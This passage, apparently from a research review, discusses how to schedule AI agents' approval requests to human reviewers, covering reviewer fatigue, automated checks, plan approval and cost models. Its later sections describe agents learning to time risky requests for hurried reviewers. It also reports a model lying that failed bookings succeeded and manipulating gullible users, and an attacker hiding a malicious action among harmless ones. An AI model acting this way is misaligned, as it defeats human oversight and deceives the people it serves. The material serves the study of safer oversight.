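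Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a longer series of requests. A program called a guard scores the risk of each action and sends the riskier ones to a human reviewer. Turan labeled 125 actions by a coding agent: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The last two groups, 83 actions, count as dangerous.

The simulated reviewer's reliability, r, is the probability of catching a dangerous action:

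r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, s is the reliability lost per request beyond C (0.02), and r_min is the minimum reliability (0.2). With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, but has a 50 percent chance of catching one at the 50th and a 20 percent chance from the 65th onward.

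| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests, escalating 64 percent of actions means 80 requests instead of 125. That is still more than three times the reviewer's capacity, but the reviewer reaches the dangerous actions among them sooner, while still fairly reliable. In exchange, the guard lets some dangerous actions run without review, which removes even the one-in-five chance that a worn-out reviewer in this model would catch them.

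Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A guard that escalates 88 percent of routine actions sends the reviewer 44 of them before the malicious action arrives, and the reviewer then approves the malicious action 40 percent of the time. A guard that escalates 26 percent sends only 13, so the reviewer is still fully reliable.

Turan tested none of this on people. He assumed that reviewers get worse and chose how fast, and acknowledges that the advantage of escalating less follows directly from that assumption. The labels are also one person's judgments. To see how much reviewers might disagree about them, Turan had a language model label the actions as a cautious persona, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The three sets of labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement,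 but human reviewers might agree more or less than that.

The percentages in the table are also hard to compare with real catch rates, because most of the "dangerous" actions, such as deploying to a test server, only needed approval, and a careful person might well approve them.

For a scheduler, the simulation's most important limitation is that the reviewer's reliability depends only on the running count of requests. A break does not restore it, and a request at a good moment lowers it as much as one at a bad moment. Timing therefore cannot affect the results, so they do not show that the number of requests matters more than their timing. An experiment to test that would have to vary both with real reviewers.

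### Fixed rules by reversibility and stakes

The simplest way to send fewer requests is to stop asking about actions that do little damage or are easy to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software blocks actions on a forbidden list, runs those on a low-risk list and asks a person about the rest.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working example for scientific computing. Agents can read logs and documentation freely and change files in the user's own project. Submitting a workflow always requires the user's confirmation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands.

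In the working day described earlier, rules like these would probably have let the agent run its tests at 9:40 and edit the configuration file at 11:15, since version control can restore the old file. This would have eliminated both badly timed requests without any model of the developer's state. The agent would still have asked, just before lunch, whether it could delete the shared branches.

If more actions were reversible, an agent could take more of them without requesting approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests checkpoints and rollback for other actions as well as code changes. For example, if the server kept deleted branches for 30 days, a branch deleted by mistake could be restored during that time. But a checkpoint can't undo sending an email or publishing a password.

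Fixed rules depend on knowing what an action does, which its text may not show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Yan built a classifier that sorted tools by their descriptions, so that users could forbid a whole category such as deletion. In a test, it missed 14 percent of the tools that such a rule should have blocked.

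Rules that apply to one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. An agent might read a password, write it to a file and publish the file, with each step allowed on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes tracking where data came from and showing the reviewer a summary of the sequence that the pending action would complete. Reviewers who saw this summary approved fewer unsafe actions than those who saw the same evidence as a log, but the sample was too small to be sure that the difference was real.

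### An automated check

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with an automated check. According to Anthropic, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip the check. Everything else goes through a fast first pass that errs toward blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

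Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, six of them bad. At these rates, the check would block five of the bad actions and four harmless ones. If the software asked the user about every blocked action, the user would see nine requests, five of them for bad actions, instead of 1,000 requests, nearly all for harmless ones. The sixth bad action would run without anyone seeing it. In practice the user would see fewer than nine requests, because Claude usually tries another approach after a block. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

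The check misses 17 percent of bad actions, so it is an improvement only for users who would catch less than 83 percent themselves. Anthropic's testers caught far less than that, but some users may catch more. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 30.8 percent of survey respondents said they review changes step by step, though that does not show how many mistakes they catch. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

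In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81 percent of unauthorized actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks.

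Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with invented cases, and the miss rate on such attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after the changes. Neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

A user can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts and let it carry out the steps without asking again. This is narrower than permission for a whole session because a plan specifies what the agent intends to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists session-wide permission as another way to reduce prompts.

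Plan approval replaces many short interruptions with one long one. In *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), 16 developers each reviewed one plan in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and another in Waypoint, a tool the researchers built. Waypoint shows the assumptions behind a plan, lets developers comment on particular parts and ends each phase with criteria for checking the work. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 8.2 minutes in the ordinary mode and 18.0 minutes in Waypoint, including the agent's revision time. Even an 8.2-minute review takes as long as about 50 ten-second approvals, so plan approval may reduce interruptions without saving much time. A scheduler would also need to find a longer gap for a plan review.

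People can approve plans carelessly too. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their reading time or went through the review quickly. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. In the experiment, developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unsupervised, but they scored no better on a quiz about the plan and the code.

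An approved plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues checked whether the finished code followed requests that developers had added to their plans. Agents failed to follow 7 of 18 requests in the ordinary mode and 2 of 33 with Waypoint. In most of the seven failures, the agent skipped tests, checks or incremental delivery. The two sets contained different kinds of requests, so they are not strictly comparable.

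These were omissions rather than dangerous additions, and the experiment did not measure whether developers would notice a harmful step in a plan. Plan approval would therefore work best with software that compares each action with the plan and asks for approval again when the agent departs from it. For example, if a developer approved a plan to "delete merged local branches", the agent would need further approval to delete branches on a shared server.

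### Capping the number of questions

A cap limits how many questions an agent can ask, regardless of topic. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested caps, which they call interruption budgets, of one, two and three questions per task. Eight language models handled customer-service tasks for simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked.

The researchers measured the burden on the user with an attention cost. Each question q costs between one and three units:

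cost(q) = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how useful the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. A language model assigns both scores. A question with r = 16 and v = 8 has a cost of 1.4 units. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human annotators judged the one with the higher cost more tiring in 75 percent of the cases where they saw a difference.

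| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share kept of the reward gained by asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their total task reward under these caps. This looks better than the results in the table because agents earned much of the reward without asking anything. Simply telling them to ask sparingly reduced the demand on people's attention by only 16 percent.

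When the agent checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the demand on the user's attention fell by a further 13 percent, with little loss of reward. Without that record, the same kind of check lowered both the reward and the usefulness of the questions for the same demand on attention. An approval scheduler could keep a similar record to avoid asking twice about the same action, though an earlier "yes" may not cover a new case.

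These results concern clarifying questions and do not show that approval requests can be capped safely. Zhang and colleagues exempted mandatory confirmations from the cap. These confirmations and other required exchanges, such as identity checks, averaged about 3.7 per session, more than the 2.8 optional questions that agents asked without a cap. When the researchers counted each required exchange as one unit, the savings fell to 37.7, 26.5 and 17.3 percent.

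Once an agent had used up its questions, the software instructed it to proceed with reasonable defaults. That is tolerable when the agent has to guess a date format, but an agent that proceeds to delete a database is acting without approval, much as Friday did when its five minutes ran out. A cap on approval requests would have to treat every request beyond the limit as refused or still waiting, so that the user loses some of the agent's work rather than the safeguard.

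### Accountability for the actions nobody reviews

People remain responsible for the consequences of actions that an automated check allows. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode but checks each action himself when working on production infrastructure. Vorwerck quotes him as saying, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Both accounts come from Anthropic's publicity for auto mode, though Kunsman's practice matches Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand.

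Being responsible for approvals does not by itself make someone review them carefully. A developer who approves 200 commands a day without reading them is still answerable for all of them. Cutting requests about harmless actions gives that developer a better chance of reading the rest, provided the software always asks about the most serious actions, even when its automated check rates them as very likely safe.

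Somebody also has to be accountable for the actions that run without a request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that major agent platforms resume a paused action only after an explicit, recorded decision. A similar record for actions that never paused could show which rule, plan or automated check allowed each one and who put it in place. If an agent deleted the shared branches under a rule that allowed all Git commands, the team could see who had written the rule and narrow it.

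## Setting the rule for when to ask

A scheduler has to turn its estimates into a decision to show a request now or hold it. The simplest rule picks the time with the lowest combined cost of interruption and delay. For a request shown after t minutes,

cost(t) = ECI(t) + d × t

where ECI(t) is the expected cost of interruption at that time and d is the cost of keeping the agent waiting for one minute.

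Suppose an agent asks to delete some old branches while the developer is writing. An interruption costs $1 if the developer is busy and nothing if they are free, and each minute of delay costs 1 cent. The model's predicted probability that the developer is busy is 0.9 now, 0.4 in 20 minutes and 0.05 in 40 minutes, just before lunch. The expected total costs are 90 cents now, 60 cents in 20 minutes (40 for the interruption and 20 for the delay) and 45 cents in 40 minutes (5 and 40), so waiting 40 minutes is cheapest. If delay cost 2 cents a minute, waiting 20 minutes would be cheapest, and at 3 cents, asking immediately would be.

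The right value of d depends on what else the agent can do while it waits for an answer. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent receives a reference number for the pending request and can work on other tasks until the answer arrives. Only the blocked action waits, so d may be close to zero until the agent runs out of other work.

An alert is also worth less if the person will soon look at the agent anyway. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel used this in a rule for email in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013, first presented in 1999). They estimated how long a message would wait until the person next checked their email unprompted, and counted an alert as worthwhile only if the delay it saved was worth more than the interruption. If the developer usually looks at the agent's window within 15 minutes, an alert now saves at most 15 cents of delay but costs 90 cents.

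### Bounded deferral

Bounded deferral sets a fixed limit on how long a request can be held, so a model that keeps predicting a better moment can't hold it indefinitely. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) used three sets of data to estimate how long messages would have to wait.

The researchers began with the two people from the Interruption Workbench study, whose high-cost periods averaged 21 and 202 seconds. They then looked at 113 employees who wrote rules defining when they were busy, based on computer activity and nearby conversation. Between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. over three working days, these employees had 4,803 busy spells, averaging 43 seconds. The great majority ended within one or two minutes.

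Horvitz and colleagues treat these lengths as an upper bound on the wait. A message can't wait longer than the busy spell it arrives in, but the average wait can exceed the average spell length because a message is more likely to arrive during a long spell than a short one. The published spell lengths have a mean of 43 seconds and a standard deviation of 52, so a message that arrives at a random point in a busy spell waits an average of (43² + 52²) / (2 × 43), or about 53 seconds.

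For the third analysis, they compared the arrival times of a week of email for a program manager and a development lead with a log of when each person was busy. With no deferral, 20 alerts would have reached the program manager during busy periods, and 80 would have reached the development lead. A four-minute limit on deferral would have cut these numbers to 4 and 0. For the development lead's most urgent email, a limit of just over one minute would have been enough. These figures were calculated from logs, and neither person tried the policy that week.

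The short waits depend on a narrow definition of "busy". If all 113 people were at work on all three days, their busy spells add up to only about ten minutes per person per day. When asked at random times, BusyBody's users usually said they were busy. The rules evidently covered only a small part of what people usually mean by "busy", and a spell may have ended whenever someone stopped typing or talking for a moment. A four-minute limit on waiting would run out before a typical meeting ended.

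An email alert appears when the limit is reached, whatever the person is doing, and that could be a bad moment to review a deletion. For an approval request, the scheduler could instead show a small notice at the limit and let the person choose when to decide, since the agent cannot act in the meantime.

### The loss from approving a bad action

Neither rule takes account of what happens if the person approves something they should have refused. Adding that loss gives

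cost(t) = ECI(t) + d × t + p × (1 − q(t)) × L

Here p is the probability that the action is bad, q(t) is the catch rate at time t, and L is the loss if a bad action goes ahead. The timing of a request affects q but usually not p or L.

Suppose the list of branches has a 1 percent chance of including one that colleagues still need, and losing that branch would cost $1,000. Then pL is $10. The table extends the earlier example with an invented catch rate for each moment.

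| Request shown | Interruption and delay | Catch rate q | Expected loss | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $0.90 | 0.2 | $8.00 | $8.90 |
| In 20 minutes | $0.60 | 0.5 | $5.00 | $5.60 |
| In 40 minutes | $0.45 | 0.1 | $9.00 | $9.45 |

Asking in 40 minutes is the best choice if only interruption and delay are counted. Including the expected loss makes it the worst choice and 20 minutes the best. The numbers are illustrative, but this pattern could arise if the developer will be back in the same repository in 20 minutes and about to leave for lunch in 40.

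The extra term matters only when pL is large enough. With these catch rates, 20 minutes is better than 40 when pL is more than about 38 cents. For a request to run some tests, with a pL of 5 cents, the full costs are 94, 63 and 50 cents, so answering just before lunch costs the least.

A scheduler can tell these cases apart without exact values of p and L. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests deciding whether to ask based on an action's reversibility, scope, cost and novelty, along with the agent's confidence that it has understood the user. Reversibility, scope and cost mostly affect L, while an unfamiliar action or an uncertain instruction raises p. Rating p and L on a rough scale of three or four levels each would separate a test run from a deletion on a shared server.

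Even at the best moment in the table, $5.00 of the $5.60 is expected loss. A backup that halved L would save $2.50, more than any reduction in the interruption cost could. If deleting the branches is worth less than $5.60 to the team, the agent should leave them alone and not ask.

The formula leaves out the value of the good work lost when the person refuses harmless actions. A full version would add this loss at each moment.

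### When the catch rate is uncertain

The estimates of q are the weakest part of the calculation. Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands, but the experiment did not show how the catch rate changes with interruptibility. If pL is $10, an error of five percentage points in q changes the expected loss by 50 cents, which is more than the difference in the combined cost of interruption and delay between the best and worst moments.

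Suppose a designer plants ten test requests at each kind of moment, and the developer refuses two, five and one of them. Those results match the catch rates in the table, but with so few tests the true rates could plausibly be from 3 to 56 percent now, 19 to 81 percent in 20 minutes, and 0 to 45 percent in 40 minutes. The ranges overlap, so the tests do not establish which moment is best.

One cautious approach is to move each estimate halfway toward the overall rate, which is 8 out of 30, or 27 percent. The full costs become $8.57, $6.77 and $8.62. Twenty minutes is still best, but by a smaller margin, and the other two are almost tied.

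A designer who ignores these uncertain differences and uses a catch rate of 27 percent throughout is assuming that the person reviews equally well at all times. The expected loss is then $7.33 at every moment, so it cancels out, and the rule again chooses 40 minutes.

The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. If people review well just before lunch, and q at 40 minutes is 0.6, the full cost at 40 minutes falls to $4.45 and that becomes the best moment on every measure. With the other estimates unchanged, the choice switches from 20 minutes to 40 once q at 40 minutes passes about 0.49. A designer can use such break-even points to decide where more test requests would be most useful.

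The catch rate may also depend on how many requests the person has already answered. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates reviewers whose accuracy varies with their accumulated workload, counting only the cases sent to them. A scheduler could similarly include each request's effect on later ones when it calculates the expected loss from asking. If one more routine request lowers q by half a percentage point for a later request with a pL of $10, it adds 5 cents to the expected loss.

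### Several agents and one person

The rule so far handles one request at a time, but many people supervise several agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can assign tasks to several agents and step in when one needs clarification, review or correction. *ParallelPilot* (2026) studied 14 developers who run agents in parallel and found that they failed to notice when agents stalled or needed input, and lost track of which session was working on which feature.

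*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this situation for clarifying questions. Each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information, and other work that does not depend on it. In each period, the agent can search existing records or continue the other work, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available in some periods and can answer one question in each. If an agent finds the information first, it withdraws its question. The total cost includes delay, searches, notifications and the time the person spends answering.

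In this model, an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner. In one example, the person is available half the time, and a search has a 50 percent chance of finding the information. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, because waiting for an answer would waste its time. If the person is available, an agent with one period of other work should ask immediately and do that work. The probability that the person has to answer a question is then 75 percent, up from 50 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use a person's attention.

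They also prove that no method that ranks tasks by scoring each one separately is always optimal. In their example, the person is always available and three agents have no other work. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 units for task A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. One search would find the missing information with probability 0.75 for A, 0.10 for B and zero for C. The table shows the lowest expected total penalty for each choice of first question.

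| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, which is more urgent. When C joins the queue, they should answer B instead. A's search will probably succeed without an answer, which leaves the person free for C. If they answered A, B's search would probably fail, and both B and C would still need them. C's arrival doesn't change A or B, so a score based only on each task's own properties cannot give the right order in both cases.

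An exact solution has to consider all the tasks together, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues therefore propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the exact cost of each task with a person to itself, and of each pair of tasks sharing one person. The extra cost of sharing is the pair's "price of shared attention":

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

Here Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the costs of the two tasks on their own, and Vᵢⱼ is their cost together. Suppose two agents can only wait, the person is available half the time, and delay costs 4 units per period for one task and 1 for the other. The person should answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, at 1 unit each, so the price is 2. To estimate the future cost of a set of tasks, the policy adds up the individual costs and the prices of all the pairs. In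 each period, it picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07 percent above the optimum and was at most 1.87 percent above it. Its cost was 18 percent lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29 percent lower than that of searching once before asking, and 31 percent lower than that of asking in random order.

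Most of that saving comes from planning each task well, not from the pairwise prices. A simpler policy that planned this way but ignored the competition for the person's attention did only about 1 percent worse on average than the pairwise policy. In a separate set of simulations, the pairwise policy's advantage grew from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48. It would therefore add little for someone with three agents, but could help someone with dozens a good deal.

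For an approval scheduler, one important assumption of the model is that the person is equally likely to be available in every period, whether or not they were available in the period before. An interruptibility model could replace that constant probability with a forecast for each period. Wang and colleagues note that real people often check in for a session and answer several questions at once, so the best plan would have questions ready when a session starts. The forecast would need to be reasonably good. When the policy underestimated availability by 0.2, its average gap rose to 0.74 percent and its worst to 10.26 percent, and the simpler policy did better.

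The other assumption is that the person's answers are always correct. This is reasonable for a question about a date format, but not for scheduling approval requests.

An agent also cannot find permission by searching the records, as it might find a missing fact. It can look for a safer way to do the job, such as archiving the branches, and withdraw its request if it finds one. If no agent has an alternative or any other work, the model again gives a simple rule, which is that the person should take the requests in order of how much harm delay would do. That order can be wrong if the person may answer some requests incorrectly.

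Suppose each minute of delay costs 4 cents for a routine request and 1 cent for a risky one with a pL of $10. Each takes a minute to answer, and answering one lowers the catch rate for the next by two percentage points. Answering the routine request first adds 20 cents to the expected loss on the risky one and 1 cent in delay costs. Answering the risky request first adds only 4 cents in delay costs, so it should come first even though delaying it costs less per minute.

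### Batches and quiet displays

Another way to share a person's attention is to show several requests at once. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz and colleagues add up the benefit of showing each message immediately and subtract the cost of a single, more complex interruption. Suppose that showing each of three requests now would avoid 25 cents in delay costs, and an alert costs 40 cents for one request or 60 cents for all three. An alert for any one request would cost more than it saves, but a single alert for all three would save 75 cents and cost 60.

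*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized field trial with 237 smartphone users in India. For two weeks, each participant received notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or not at all. Those who received them three times a day reported better attention, better mood and less stress than those who received them as usual. ScienceAlert reports that three deliveries a day also worked better than hourly ones. People who received no notifications gained few of these benefits and were more anxious about missing something.

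These results are self-reported, and about a third of those who began the study completed too few surveys to be included in the analysis. Participants could also open any app to check for messages between deliveries. A scheduler should likewise let people open the queue whenever they like.

Three deliveries a day would be too few for most agents. If delay costs 1 cent a minute, a request that just missed the morning batch would cost $3.60 by 3 p.m. Delivering batches at natural breaks, such as the end of a meeting, would reduce the wait.

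The trial did not measure how well people judged the requests in a batch. Grouping requests from the same project might help, because the person has to recall the background only once, but a long list could encourage them to approve everything. The scheduler should put the riskiest requests first and require a separate answer to each one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer, risk level and period, and tracking how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on them. That limit could also cap the size of a batch.

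A request can also stay visible without requiring an answer. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop prototype called Orvlet that shows each running task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds if nothing needs the user's attention. The agent's questions also appear at the edge of the screen, without moving the cursor into a reply box, and stay there until the user reads or dismisses them.

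A display like this makes interruptions less disruptive and lets people pick their own moment, which may be better than one a model picks. Jin and colleagues have not tested whether people notice the questions in time. They suggest keeping questions that can wait quietly accessible and using stronger signals for urgent ones. They also warn that grouping requests can delay urgent decisions.

### People who are already waiting

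Some users are waiting for the agent when it makes a request. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch errors, though this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven said they switched to other work. Participants found it hard to choose between watching and switching because they could not predict the wait, which one said could be five seconds or an hour.

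Someone watching the agent's window should see its request immediately, because the interruption barely disrupts them and they still have the task in mind, which may help them judge the request. An interruptibility model could misjudge this situation, since a person reading the agent's output may look busy or produce no activity at all. It would be more reliable to make a simple exception and show the request immediately if the agent's window is in front and the person has used it in the last minute or so.

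Holding requests can also mislead users, because someone who glances at the agent may assume it is still working if the scheduler hides a pending request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists a similar fault, in which the screen shows "Nothing running" while the agent is waiting for approval. The display should always show that a request is waiting, even when the scheduler holds back the alert.

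The people Pu and colleagues interviewed objected to pop-ups and wanted any help during the wait to stay in the background until they asked for it. They were talking about suggestions, which a user can ignore without blocking the agent, but a quiet notice would suit many approval requests too.

### Emergencies

In an emergency, the cost of delay outweighs the other costs. Suppose a company's website is down, each minute costs $5, and an agent asks to restart the database. With the other numbers from the earlier example, asking now costs $8.90 in total, and asking in 20 minutes costs $105.40. The scheduler should interrupt a meeting for this request, even though the person may review it badly.

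The catch rate is still only 0.2, so the scheduler should also look for a better reviewer. It could send the request to a colleague on call, who expects such interruptions and may know the system better. A person can also give permission in advance for steps that limit the damage, such as pausing a failing job, so the agent can take them without waiting.

The urgency of a request depends on what else is happening. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, gives the example of a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from work, a health alert and a series of family messages about a school event. The warning takes priority, and the messages can wait for a summary. But if the messages report that a child is on the way to the hospital, they take priority, and a colleague may have to deal with the warning. A scheduler that receives only approval requests cannot compare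 them with other events, so the user needs a way to silence everything, including requests marked urgent.

### When nobody answers

A scheduler also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Joshi describes three options for an agent harness, the program that connects a language model to its tools. The harness can refuse the action after a time limit, wait indefinitely, or wait indefinitely but send one reminder. Four of the five harnesses that Joshi tested on this point wait indefinitely. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) specifies that when an approval request times out, the system should end the operation or keep holding it.

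All these options keep the action from running. Silence should never count as consent, because a person who has not answered may not have seen the request. Scerri and colleagues found that an early version of Electric Elves broke this rule. When bounded deferral reaches its time limit, the agent must show the request and still wait for approval.

If an agent runs unattended, such as overnight or on a schedule, Joshi recommends immediately refusing any action that needs approval and telling the agent that nobody is present, so it can finish whatever doesn't depend on that action. If the person is only in a meeting, it is better to hold the request, because an immediate refusal would throw away work they would have approved an hour later.

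The record should distinguish a refusal from a request that expired. An agent told only that its action was "denied" may try a different route to the same result, and a scheduler that counts expired requests as refusals will estimate the person's preferences incorrectly. Joshi recommends that every refusal name its source and state that the action did not take place.

A late approval can also be out of date. Suppose the agent asks at 11:00 to delete forty branches, a colleague adds new work to one of them at noon, and the developer approves the deletion at 2:00. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* saves the exact details of the action when the agent asks and uses them after approval. This prevents the agent from changing the list in the meantime, but it does not reveal that a branch has changed.

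In *Faramesh* (2026), by contrast, a person's approval does not directly authorize the action. The system records the approval, then evaluates the action again under current conditions before running it. A scheduler that holds requests for long periods should run only what the person saw, and should ask again if the branches have changed since the request.

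## Keeping an agent from timing requests to win approval

The scheduling rule in the previous section counts a careless approval as a likely loss. A scheduler that learns from experience will do the same only if somebody records those losses. Software can easily record whether a person approved a request, but rarely whether they should have. If developers reward a scheduler for approvals, it will learn to send requests when people tend to say yes, including when they don't read what they're approving.

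### How approvals become a reward

Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, already trains timing on a record of this kind. Its Tab feature suggests a developer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 points for a suggestion the developer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

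0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

points, which is positive only when p is above 25 percent. Cursor trained Tab by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn more reward. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher.

That is a sensible way to time suggestions, because a developer who accepts a poor one can see it and delete it. The same reward would be dangerous for approval requests. Take a scheduler that earns one point per approval and handles 1,000 requests, 50 of which the person should refuse. When the person reads carefully, they approve 96 percent of the harmless requests and 20 percent of the bad ones. When they are in a hurry, they approve 98 and 90 percent. Each harmless action is worth $1 to them, and each bad one costs them $20. (All these numbers are invented.)

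| Moment | Harmless requests approved | Bad requests approved | Scheduler's reward | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 912 of 950 | 10 of 50 | 922 | $712 |
| In a hurry | 931 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 976 | $31 |

The scheduler earns 54 more points at hurried moments, and 35 of the 54 extra approvals are for bad actions. It can learn to favor these moments from training data that show only that requests at, say, 4:55 p.m. earn more than requests at 10 a.m., so nobody has to program a preference for careless review. The assumption that hurry reduces care is plausible, since people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they oversee agents less closely when they are short of time.

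An agent trained to complete tasks has the same incentive if it controls when it asks, because a refusal often leaves the task unfinished. It also has information about the action that a scheduler may lack. In the example, asking when the person is hurried raises the chance of approval by 2 percentage points for a harmless request and by 70 for a bad one. If waiting for such a moment reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 points, the agent benefits from waiting only when the request is bad. It would therefore earn the most reward by sending harmless requests immediately and delaying bad ones, so its timing would look normal nearly all the time.

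### The feedback loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that training could make this kind of problem worse over time. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and judge deployed agents by measures such as completed tasks and user disapproval. A tired reviewer approves more quickly. If developers treat those approvals as successes, further training favors whatever produced them, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These discourage careful review, so later approvals are an even poorer guide to whether the agent's actions were right.

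An agent may end up timing its requests for when reviewers are tired, even if no developer wants that. Developers measure approval, but they want correct actions that somebody has examined, and this difference is enough to cause the problem. Mitchell and colleagues write that an agent able to predict what a reviewer is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing to avoid detection.

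Mitchell and colleagues support this argument with studies of separate steps, such as people's tendency to accept automated suggestions and to prefer models that flatter them, but they do not show a deployed agent going through the whole loop. Retraining is the step that depends most on developers' choices. A company would break the loop there if it neither trained on approvals nor used them to select new versions.

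Training on real use may also correct such problems. Cursor retrains Composer, its programming agent, on users' responses as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a model can cheat on a simulated test unnoticed, but real users who need working code complain, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. This depends on users noticing the problem, and someone who approved a deletion without reading it may discover the missing branch a month later and not connect it to the approval.

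### Models that learned which users to mislead

The closest experimental evidence concerns what a model writes rather than when it asks for approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

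They used four settings: therapy-like conversations, booking a trip or a table, advice on risky decisions, and political questions. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Harmful behavior appeared in every setting within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none.

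In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded the model for harmful encouragement. The model received notes on each user's history and character, which might describe the user as gullible or independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. In further tests with half the users gameable, it learned similar behavior when the two groups differed only subtly in their first messages, or when it could tell them apart only by their second message.

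The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all.

A hurried moment resembles a gameable user in that an agent can recognize it and get a better response to a bad request than it otherwise would. The 2 percent result suggests that an agent could learn to exploit such moments even if they are rare. The experiment also shows that a model can behave well with 98 percent of users and badly with the rest, so average behavior is a poor test.

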